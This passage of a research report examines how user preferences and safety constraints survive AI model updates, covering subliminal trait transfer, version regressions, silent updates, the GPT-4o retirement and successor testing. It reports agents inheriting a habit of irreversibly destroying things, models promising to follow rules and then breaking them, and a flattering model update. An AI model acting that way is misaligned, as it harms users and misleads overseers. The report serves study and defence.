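The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes many, and it doesn't predict how large the effect will be. It also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher whose preference for owls comes from an instruction, since the instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights. The theorem gives no reason to expect transfer between models with different starting weights, but it doesn't rule it out.

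### What carries the trait

The teacher's number sequences look ordinary. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher with a preference for pandas from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how such data can still change the student.

Zur, Ying and colleagues (2025) suggested an explanation called *token entanglement*, in which making a model more likely to write "owl" necessarily makes it more likely to write certain unrelated number tokens, and vice versa. A student that learns to write those numbers would therefore become more likely to write "owl".

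Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found that the effect persisted when they trained students only on tokens without such links. They traced it instead to *divergence tokens*, the few places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. When they excluded those places from training, the effect disappeared.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how the signal in divergence tokens turns into a liking for an animal. A *steering vector* is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during training. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote its numbers, its students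 hardly acquired the preference. When they reversed the matching shift inside a trained student, more than half of the behaviour disappeared.

This account also predicts which preferences will pass to a student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to an untrained model never made it prefer the animal, and no student acquired the preference.

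The steering account has more support than the entanglement account. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared several measures with the preferences that Qwen students acquired in 12 settings. A measure based on steering had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with those preferences, while two measures based on entangled tokens had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44. The steering account is compatible with the evidence on divergence tokens, since the student could learn the steering vector mainly from those few tokens.

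It is less clear how much the order of the numbers matters. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies largely destroyed the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. The small Pythia models kept 40% to 92% of the effect, but OLMo models kept only 5% to 36%. The signal may therefore take different forms in different models.

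### LoRA training and shared base models

Most experiments on models with public weights train the student through LoRA adapters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on this method. In Qwen, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and only with optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight.

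In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported results that contradict both findings. They trained all the weights of Pythia-160M using a plain optimizer without this adjustment, and the preference still passed, so LoRA is not always necessary. But Pythia-160M has about a fortieth as many weights as the Qwen model and was not trained as a chat assistant, so Nief and colleagues may still be right about the models they tested.

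Tang and colleagues also tested what the teacher and student need to have in common. They trained many students on number sequences with different settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column shows the typical rise in probability among the students counted.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
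|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, so traits can pass between models that don't share weights, data or architecture, though the effect is usually large only when they do. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training long enough to reduce the students' general language ability.

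Liu and colleagues found transfer closer to zero with larger chat models. They tested all six pairings of different models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and gave each student the 10,000 sequences that should have suited it best. The students named the owl in 0.8% to 2.1% of answers, compared with 6.8% to 29.3% when teacher and student were the same model. Tang and colleagues searched many settings for any sign of transfer, while Liu and colleagues measured its size under one fixed training budget. The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

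Traits pass between different models more easily in another kind of distillation, where the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues saw a preference for bears pass this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. The trait is less hidden here, though, because the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even where the text contains none. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names from training sharply reduced the effect, and almost eliminated it between a small Pythia model and a larger one.

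### Which traits get through

van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the main result in Qwen and found a weaker effect in Gemma, but almost none in Ministral, a model of similar size to Qwen. They don't know why Ministral resists it. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. The control student named Donald Trump in 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher told to favour Trump did so in about 78%. Some preferences moved the wrong way. Qwen students named the elephant, dog and tiger less often after training on numbers from teachers that liked those animals.

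The effect also occurs with more useful training data. Egan and colleagues had Qwen teachers summarise news stories and removed anything that hinted at the preferred animal. A liking for whales still appeared in nearly 100% of the student's answers, but a liking for giraffes didn't pass to the student at all. The giraffe result agrees with Blank and colleagues' failure to steer the same model towards giraffes.

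Sometimes the student acquires a similar preference instead of the teacher's. When a teacher was told that its favourite colour was emerald, its student became more inclined towards green than towards emerald. Zhao and Zhong looked at 900 cases in which a teacher had a preference, such as a favourite colour, animal or city. In 678 of those cases, training raised the probability of some other answer more than that of the teacher's preferred one.

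How often a student shows an inherited trait can also depend on the system prompt. Qwen's default system prompt is a short text before every conversation that gives the model's name and maker. Nief and colleagues kept this prompt in place while training a student on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves. The student then named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the prompt and 12.9% without it.

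A trait can last through several generations of students. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same base model that learned from numbers its predecessor generated. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. These averages come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

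Without the default system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls. Their internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction on every test question. When Vo and colleagues added a student's shift to the untrained model, that model mentioned owls even without the prompt. A developer who tests a student under a different system prompt could therefore miss a trait that users will encounter later.

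### An unsafe habit in cleaned agent data

An assistant that can take actions may inherit habits in how it acts. In Dang and colleagues' study, Llama students chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of tasks, with rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in the three training runs. Part of the rise came from the style of the training examples, which were short plans that committed immediately to one action. Students of a comparison teacher that used the same style but lacked the destructive habit chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of tasks.

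In a more realistic test, the agents could look into a case before acting, and their actions took effect. The first group of students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of sessions, compared with 11.2% for students of the comparison teacher and 6.4% for the original model.

Stricter filtering didn't help. The researchers had already discarded every example that matched any of 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "remove" and "wipe". They then had another model check the remaining 1,200 examples for any hint of destruction. It removed one, and the new students were no safer, at 41.8%. The first filter may even have helped pass on the habit, because it removed so many of the destructive teacher's examples that the selection of remaining tasks could itself have been informative. But larger models still passed on the habit when the filter left most of their examples in place, so this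 can't be the whole explanation.

The habit also passed to a model from another family, though unreliably. Qwen students of a Llama teacher chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of tasks on average, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, but in one of the three runs the rate was only 3.6%. A teacher that was destructive only when a particular phrase was present passed on none of this conditional behaviour, possibly because it had learned the habit less firmly than the other teachers.

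A model can pass a trait to a student without writing any of the student's training examples. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own answers, with another model scoring each one. The student acquired the scoring model's hidden trait through the scores.

### Ways to block the transfer and what they cost

Since filtering the text isn't enough, most defences change the training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalise the student for moving away from the base model, using the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The penalty is strongest during the first pass over the data and then falls to zero, so that the student can still learn its task. The developer doesn't need to know what the trait is.

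Ordinary training on worked solutions to school mathematics raised the average probability of the teacher's animal by 3.32 points, and the penalty reduced this increase to 0.85 points. The students' mathematics scores rose by an average of 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, but Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less with the penalty than without it. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the student's layers worked less consistently.

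Liu and colleagues limit how far training moves the student, but only in the direction that corresponds to a known trait. In Qwen, this reduced the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, suppressing animal preferences lowered accuracy by about four points. With an ordinary KL penalty, suppressing misaligned answers in Qwen by the same amount lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Yanagisawa and colleagues got a better trade-off between suppression and accuracy from their penalty, probably in part because they relaxed it as training went on, although the tasks also differed.

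A developer often won't know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues train the same base model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher, such as number sequences, word lists and summaries. Each kind of data teaches different skills, but the hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their method looks for a direction in which the average change is large relative to its variance across the training runs. For example, if three runs move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along one direction, and by 0, 4 and 5 along another, the average changes are 1 and 3. Dividing by the variances gives 150 and about 0.6, so the first direction stands out.

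When the researchers greatly amplified the direction they had found, the model began to mention its preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait. Subtracting the right amount of that direction removed the preference without harming performance on the tasks they measured. The method requires a separate training run for each kind of data, and so far it has worked only on one Qwen model with animal preferences. It would also miss a trait that affects some kinds of data much more than others.

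Choosing a student from a different model family is a simpler precaution, and it is effective, judging by Liu and colleagues' figures. But given Tang and colleagues' results, it isn't guaranteed to work, particularly when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

### Could Hanna's tastes leak into a successor?

Nobody appears to have tested subliminal learning with a real user's accumulated preferences, so any answer is an inference. Hanna's standing instructions come before her conversations, much as the instruction about owls came before the number task. If her provider removed those instructions and trained a new version of the same base model on her assistant's answers, it would unintentionally repeat the experiment.

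The owl student, however, learned from 10,000 replies that all came from a teacher with one strong preference, whereas Hanna's answers would be a small part of the training data, mixed with those of many people who want other things. One user's preference therefore seems unlikely to pass into a model that everybody uses, and a preference that many users share would have a better chance, though Vo and colleagues describe the effect of such mixing as an open question. If one of Hanna's tastes did pass into the model, it would affect other people's answers too, and she would have no entry to inspect or delete.

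The risk is greater when the old personal model on Hanna's phone generates all the training data for the new one, because that model has one person's traits. An upgrade to a different base model would probably weaken the effect. A new adapter for the same base would lack that protection and could inherit habits that neither Hanna nor the vendor intended to keep.

This effect is not a reliable way to preserve a preference. Two training runs with the same data can give very different results, a change of system prompt can hide the trait, and a major upgrade often brings a new base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that tests with owl-loving teacher models can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. The difference would matter for Hanna's allergy, because a student of an assistant that had to avoid nuts might only become more likely to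 mention them.

Her mail rule is even less likely to pass this way, because it applies only when the assistant is about to delete or send something. The one conditional habit that Dang and colleagues tried to pass on didn't reach the students. A provider's defences could also remove habits that users want to keep. In one test, Yanagisawa and colleagues trained a student on French data, and their penalty kept it answering English questions in English. The same penalty might stop a student from picking up a style the user wants, such as Hanna's short answers. A provider that wants the new model to write briefly should put short answers in the training data and check that the student learned from them.

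## When the provider replaces or updates the model

Hanna's assistant can change without her doing anything. Her provider may announce a new model, or it may change something but keep the same model name. Either way, her memory store and standing instructions usually stay in place, so if she loses anything, it is the way the assistant behaved.

### Regressions between versions

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. Correct code wrapped in formatting marks also counted as a failure, but software that ran the replies directly would have broken either way. A workshop version of the paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time* (2023), reports that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions, and that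 this was a common factor behind many of the changes. This finding matters more to Hanna than the one about code, because her mail rule is an instruction.

Later papers disagree about what the comparison shows. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says the code result fell without any version change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the versions tested were explicitly different. On that reading, the comparison shows that a newer version can be much worse at something, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI hid a change.

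Echterhoff and colleagues measured how often individual answers get worse when a company replaces the base model under its product and retrains the adapter in the same way. They tested how well the models chose the continuation of a short scene. Replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 barely changed accuracy, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all the questions were negative flips, meaning that the old model answered them correctly and the new one did not. Replacing Phi 1.5 with Phi 2 raised accuracy on the same test from 69.8% to 78.0%, with only 3.1% negative flips.

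Across the tests, updates that improved average performance less tended to make more previously right answers wrong. So a minor update can disturb users more than a major one.

### Training the new version to agree with the old one

MUSCLE, the method that Echterhoff and colleagues propose, reduces these losses with a second round of training:

1. The developer trains an ordinary adapter for the new base model.
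2. A copy of that adapter, the *compatibility adapter*, goes through the task's training examples again, one token at a time.
3. Where the copy's most probable next token is correct, training moves its probabilities towards those of the ordinary new model.
4. Where that token is wrong, training moves its probabilities towards those of the old model.
5. The developer installs only the new base model and the compatibility adapter.

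For each token, let *m* be 1 if the copy is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training then reduces the average over all tokens of

*m* × KL(old, copy) + (1 − *m*) × KL(new, copy)

where KL is the same divergence that Heirloom uses to compare two sets of probabilities. The copy moves towards the old model even where the old model was wrong too, so that familiar mistakes stay the same.

On the Llama update, the method cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%, perhaps because the adapter combined what both models had learned. The method doesn't always help. On the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on the same test rose slightly, to 3.3%. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the school mathematics problems, and learning from it lowered its successor's score from 30.0% to 27.0%.

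A developer needs the weights and adapters of both versions and the training data for the task. Echterhoff and colleagues didn't cover updates that change the vocabulary. A company that makes a model or builds on public weights can meet these conditions, but Hanna and developers who reach a commercial model over the internet can't.

### No general warning sign

Developers who can't prevent the losses would benefit from knowing which answers are at risk. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu compared possible warning signs on five updates between models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and on the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Some signs came from one model, such as low confidence in its answer, while others measured how much the two versions' probabilities differed.

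They scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 across the five main updates. Those scores cover only questions the old model had answered correctly, and a product in use has no answer key to identify them. Over all the questions, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

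For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the two versions added information more often, but the best comparison varied between updates. Combining several signs rarely beat the best single one. The old model's low confidence did not consistently indicate which answers would be lost. It scored 0.74 to 0.84 on the multiple-choice questions but only 0.44 to 0.64 on one of the programming tests, which had few lost answers.

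Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. In the three examples they describe, the better sign caught 29% to 40% of the lost answers. But going back to the old model also gave up some answers that only the new one got right, and just one example showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. They picked the signs after seeing the results, so a real product would probably do worse. The method would also require keeping the old model in service and having access to internal data that commercial models don't expose.

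All of these tests have correct answers. Nobody has shown that any of these signs would predict whether an assistant will still wait for Hanna's approval, which is a different kind of question.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Developers request a model by name. Some names are *aliases*, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Others refer to a *snapshot*, a single version that is supposed to stay fixed. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases.

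*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see but isn't publicly disclosed. The change needn't involve the model's weights. A new safety filter, a revised system prompt or a different rule for choosing which model answers can also change the behavior users see under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine AI companies make public.

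| What the company makes public | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that stays fixed | 5 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each alias now points to | 2 of 9 |
| Changes relevant to safety, marked as such in the notes | 2 of 9 |
| Which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |
| A way to verify that the model in service is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

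One person did the scoring and a co-author then audited the evidence, so individual entries could be wrong. The row about chatbots is the important one for someone like Hanna, who uses a chat app. A developer can often ask for a fixed version, but she can't even find out which version she has.

Providers do not intend every change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok on X. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's responses worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

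To see how common unannounced changes are, Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 model services from ten providers, over more than four months of 2025. They flagged 37 sudden shifts in the returned probabilities. All but three involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. OpenAI's 19 services showed none. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier shifts, two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 shifts are suspected changes, not confirmed model updates, because the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

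### A disputed case from 2026

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a change under a model name that is supposed to be fixed. An agent tried 11 ways of answering questions, GPT-4o judged which answers were better, and the agent then used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how much habits learned on one type of task affected what the agent later learned on another, with 0 meaning no effect.

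In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, all eight runs gave exactly 0. The procedure and the dated model name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, were the same both times. A difference that large was very unlikely to be chance, so Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

The effect's disappearance could have other explanations. Liu's requests went through a reseller's proxy, and the reseller could have changed the model or its settings. On June 27, Liu repeated the test by another route, and the effect returned, at 0.99 in one direction and 1.17 in the other. Liu takes this as confirmation that the effect is real, but it also makes a lasting change by OpenAI less likely. Exact zeros in every run could also mean that the judge's verdicts weren't reaching the agent. Liu excluded a different GPT-4o result as a data error after its scores came out zero.

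The case shows that something between a user and a model can change for weeks while the model's name stays the same, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI altered the snapshot.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

The best-documented case is the replacement of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
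|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made the model too flattering |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most users lose access to GPT-4o |
| Within days | OpenAI brings GPT-4o back after protests |
| September 27, 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that emotional conversations may switch to another model |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
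| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT |
| February 17, 2026 | OpenAI removes "chatgpt-4o-latest" from its service for developers |

The September switch applied regardless of which model the user had selected. Someone who had campaigned to get GPT-4o back could select it and still receive answers from a different model partway through a conversation.

Developers also lost access to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew, which had been available through the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest". OpenAI had said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot, but Wu found that it never released a snapshot of the later version. The newest snapshot dates from November 2024, so even a developer with full access can't go back to the GPT-4o that people were using in its last year.

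### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post using a set of ten codes. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6% described both. More than half fitted none of the codes.

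People in the first group had learned the model's quirks and built their work around them. One called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and described its removal without notice as a huge blow. They found GPT-5 less creative and less pleasant to work with. People in the second group wrote about losing a friend or a source of comfort. Some had named their assistant, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

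The third complaint was about losing a choice. Among posts that mentioned this, 27.7% also spoke of users' rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 51.6% did. Posts that mentioned losing a choice weren't clearly more likely to express grief, so anger about the decision seems partly separate from attachment to the model.

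These figures describe a protest, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users felt the same way. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

Wu's study covers a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini coded the posts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way it talked, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. Only 11% mentioned personalized help or a shared history of working together. A post could count under two reasons.

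The low figure for shared history matters because history is what a memory store can carry over. Most of these users described things that came from the model's weights and were not in any export file. Even a perfect transfer of every saved memory would not have resolved most of the complaints.

### A test of whether empathy had changed

Many users said the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Each model went through each conversation five times, which produced 2,100 responses in total. An automated judge scored the responses from 1 to 10.

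| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer model, GPT-5-mini, missed fewer emergencies than GPT-4o but more readily gave advice that should have come from a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. When a user described panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

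Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in caution for a loss of empathy, but their evidence is too weak to settle that. They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so the results may not hold for GPT-5. The judge was a language model in EmpathyC, a commercial scoring product from the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. All three models also scored close to the top of the empathy scale, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

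The test also left out much of what the protesters valued. It used prewritten user messages, and the models had no memory of earlier conversations. A score for emotional attunement may miss a change in humor, rhythm or warmth that someone would notice after a year of daily use. The protesters may have noticed a real change but mistaken it for a change in empathy.

The two safety results are more useful because they show differences in behavior that a user might never notice when comparing the models by impression alone. For example, someone in a crisis is in a poor position to judge whether the assistant has recognized it.

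### When a user wants back what the provider changed for safety

According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Some of the protesters wanted that closeness back. Better memory can't restore it, because OpenAI changed the model's behavior on purpose.

Hanna's mail rule creates no such conflict because it makes the assistant more careful. A provider has no safety reason to drop it, and a successor that ignores it is worse for her. The conflict arises when a user wants a less cautious assistant, such as one that always agrees or never suggests seeing a doctor. Users often can't tell a deliberate change from an accidental one, since only two of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined mark safety changes in their release notes.

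The first argument for continuity is that users have spent months learning how to get good results from one model and must start again when the provider replaces it. Even if the new model scores better on average, it is worse for users whose tasks are among the negative flips. Ending access abruptly can also do harm, particularly to people who relied on the model for emotional support. Lai suggests that companies offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to the new model. Researchers and regulators also need a model to stay the same so that their earlier tests still describe what people are using.

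The main argument for replacing a model concerns the people who don't protest. If the old model misses signs of self-harm, keeping it in service exposes its most attached users to a known weakness, and they are the least likely to switch on their own. An old model also takes up hardware and staff time that could go to a better one.

In September, OpenAI tried a compromise that let users keep the old model but switched sensitive conversations to a different one. The dispute continued. About 8% of the posts Wu could code were mainly about interventions like this, with complaints that the model had become more rigid or less capable. Users might have accepted the compromise more readily if they had been able to see when and why a switch happened.

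Most arguments for continuity are arguments for notice, choice and time to adjust, and a provider can offer all three without keeping a model forever. Safety is a strong reason to remove a model when a specific weakness puts people at risk, but it doesn't justify removing one on the day its successor launches, as OpenAI did in August 2025, unless the danger is urgent.

### What providers promise

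Developers get the clearest commitments. Anthropic says in its documentation that its aliases "update over time" and that, since the Claude 4.6 generation, its full model names refer to fixed versions. Google says its automatically updated aliases always point to the latest stable Gemini model. OpenAI offers dated snapshots alongside names such as "gpt-5". A version with a fixed name shouldn't change while it is available, but the provider can still retire it.

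Retirement dates also depend on who runs the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own developer service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10. A company that needs more time may be able to move to another host. That doesn't help Hanna, because her memory store and settings belong to the chat app.

Users of chat apps have less to rely on. In August 2025, GPT-4o disappeared for most ChatGPT users when its successor launched. OpenAI later gave about two weeks' notice before retiring the model permanently.

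In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring back a retired model, but it doesn't give users a right to use one.

The notice period is more useful to Hanna than an archive she can't open. While both models are available, she can give them the same requests and compare what they do. After the old model is retired, she can compare the new assistant only with old conversations and her memory.

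## Testing whether preferences and constraints survived

While both assistants are available, someone can give them the same requests and compare what they do. A provider can automate thousands of such runs, and Hanna can try a few by hand. The procedure is the same for both:

1. List what the old assistant holds about the user.
2. Sort the list into items to keep, items to ask the user about again, and items to drop.
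3. For each item to keep, write situations in which it should change what the assistant does.
4. Run the old assistant on these situations twice.
5. Run the successor on the same situations.
6. Compare their actions, item by item.
7. Accept the successor, reject it, or test further.

The steps don't include asking the successor whether it will follow the rules, because the models Kang and colleagues tested promised to comply even in the runs where they later broke a rule.

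### Which items to keep

Hanna's list comes from her standing instructions, her stored memories, her scheduled tasks and any rules she can find in old chats.

| Item | Where it came from | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete or send mail without approval | Hanna | Keep, in her own words |
| Nut allergy | Hanna | Keep |
| Short answers in metric units | Hanna | Keep |
| Friday timesheet reminder | The assistant's promise | Keep, and check that the task exists |
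| "Deletes newsletters after 30 days" | The assistant's suggestion | Ask again |
| "Impatient with long explanations" | The assistant's guess | Ask again |
| Permission to delete freely in May | Hanna, since withdrawn | Drop |

Hanna can confirm or reject a guess in a few seconds, which is much safer than letting the successor treat it as her decision.

Dropping old entries matters as much as keeping current ones. In one test in *TEPA* (2026), users' preferences eventually reversed completely. After that, an assistant whose memory only added entries succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one with no memory. Letting the newest entry replace the older one helped, but the assistant still did worse than with no memory. It caught up only when the software also withdrew preferences that newer feedback had contradicted.

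Adding a correction next to the old entry may not be enough. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information made a memory out of date. Models that recognised the memory was out of date didn't necessarily act on the new information, and models easily accepted questions that assumed the old fact was still true. If Hanna has sold her car, a good test question is "Where should I park when I visit my sister?" To grade replies after a preference changes, a tester can use the format of *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), in which the grader receives the old preference, the new one, the question, the expected behaviour and the reply, and checks whether the reply follows the new preference.

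### Situations that put an item to the test

A test of Hanna's mail rule needs requests that give the assistant a reason to delete something, in an invented mailbox where mistakes do no harm. The situations should differ in wording, in the mail they contain and in how long ago Hanna stated the rule. Some should continue after the software has summarised the conversation. In others, Hanna should approve the deletion, because an assistant that never deletes mail would otherwise pass.

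Tests that use only polite, simple requests can miss a difference between models. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, adding a persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 4.1 points when nobody applied pressure and by 10.0 points when someone argued that the rule didn't apply. Each figure comes from only 120 runs per condition, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

Faulty tools can also expose unreliable behaviour. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made an agent's tools fail at random and gave it three attempts at each task. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once hardly changed, but the share it passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. Only the stricter measure matters for a rule like Hanna's, because one successful attempt doesn't restore mail that another attempt deleted.

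The test itself may be broken. Before their main experiment, Goyal and Ray checked that scores fell when they removed the memory and recovered when they supplied the right evidence. These checks exposed four bugs. One bug reused stored answers when the same test ran again, which would have made the variation between runs look like zero. A tester can run a similar check by removing the mail rule from the old assistant. If the assistant deletes no more mail than it did with the rule, the situations don't test the rule.

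### Running the old assistant twice

The second run of the old assistant measures how much its answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose its answers average 84 words in the first run and 90 in the second. If the successor averages 93, Hanna has little reason to think it is wordier, but an average of 140 would be a clear change.

The two runs and the successor's run should use the same memory, settings and situations. Otherwise a change in the results might come from the memory format or a shorter reasoning limit instead of the new model.

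### Why items need different pass marks

An average works for tone, because a few long answers among many short ones do little harm, but it doesn't work for the rule against deleting mail without approval. In a hypothetical set of 400 test runs, 300 check style and 100 check the mail rule. The old assistant gets the style right in 270 and never breaks the rule, so it scores 370 out of 400, or 92.5%. The successor gets the style right in 294 but deletes mail without approval in five, so it scores 389, or 97.3%, and Hanna would switch to it if she chose by the average.

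Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, avoid this by separating failures that have a reasonable price, such as wasted staff time, from severe ones that don't. Each severe failure has its own maximum probability, and a system that exceeds it is out, however well it does elsewhere. Only the remaining systems compete on usefulness and cost. Ye and colleagues apply the same principle to each test run:

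score = safety × (*a* × completion + *b* × robustness)

Here *a* and *b* are weights that add up to 1, and robustness measures recovery from tool failures. Safety is 0 if the agent takes any forbidden action, so an agent that tidies an inbox perfectly but deletes one message without permission scores 0.

### How many runs are enough

The successor could tidy the test mailbox 100 times without breaking the rule and still have a true violation rate of about 3%. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 2.95%. In general, after *n* clean runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial.

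The last column of this table assumes that Hanna asks for a tidy inbox once a week and that the true rate is at the upper limit.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate | Chance of at least one violation in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 79% |
| 300 | 1% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The limit also depends on how well the tester looked. When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A hundred short sessions, for example, give little evidence about whether an assistant will follow a rule it has to remember for months.

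Comparing two models takes more runs. The number needed for each model is roughly

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

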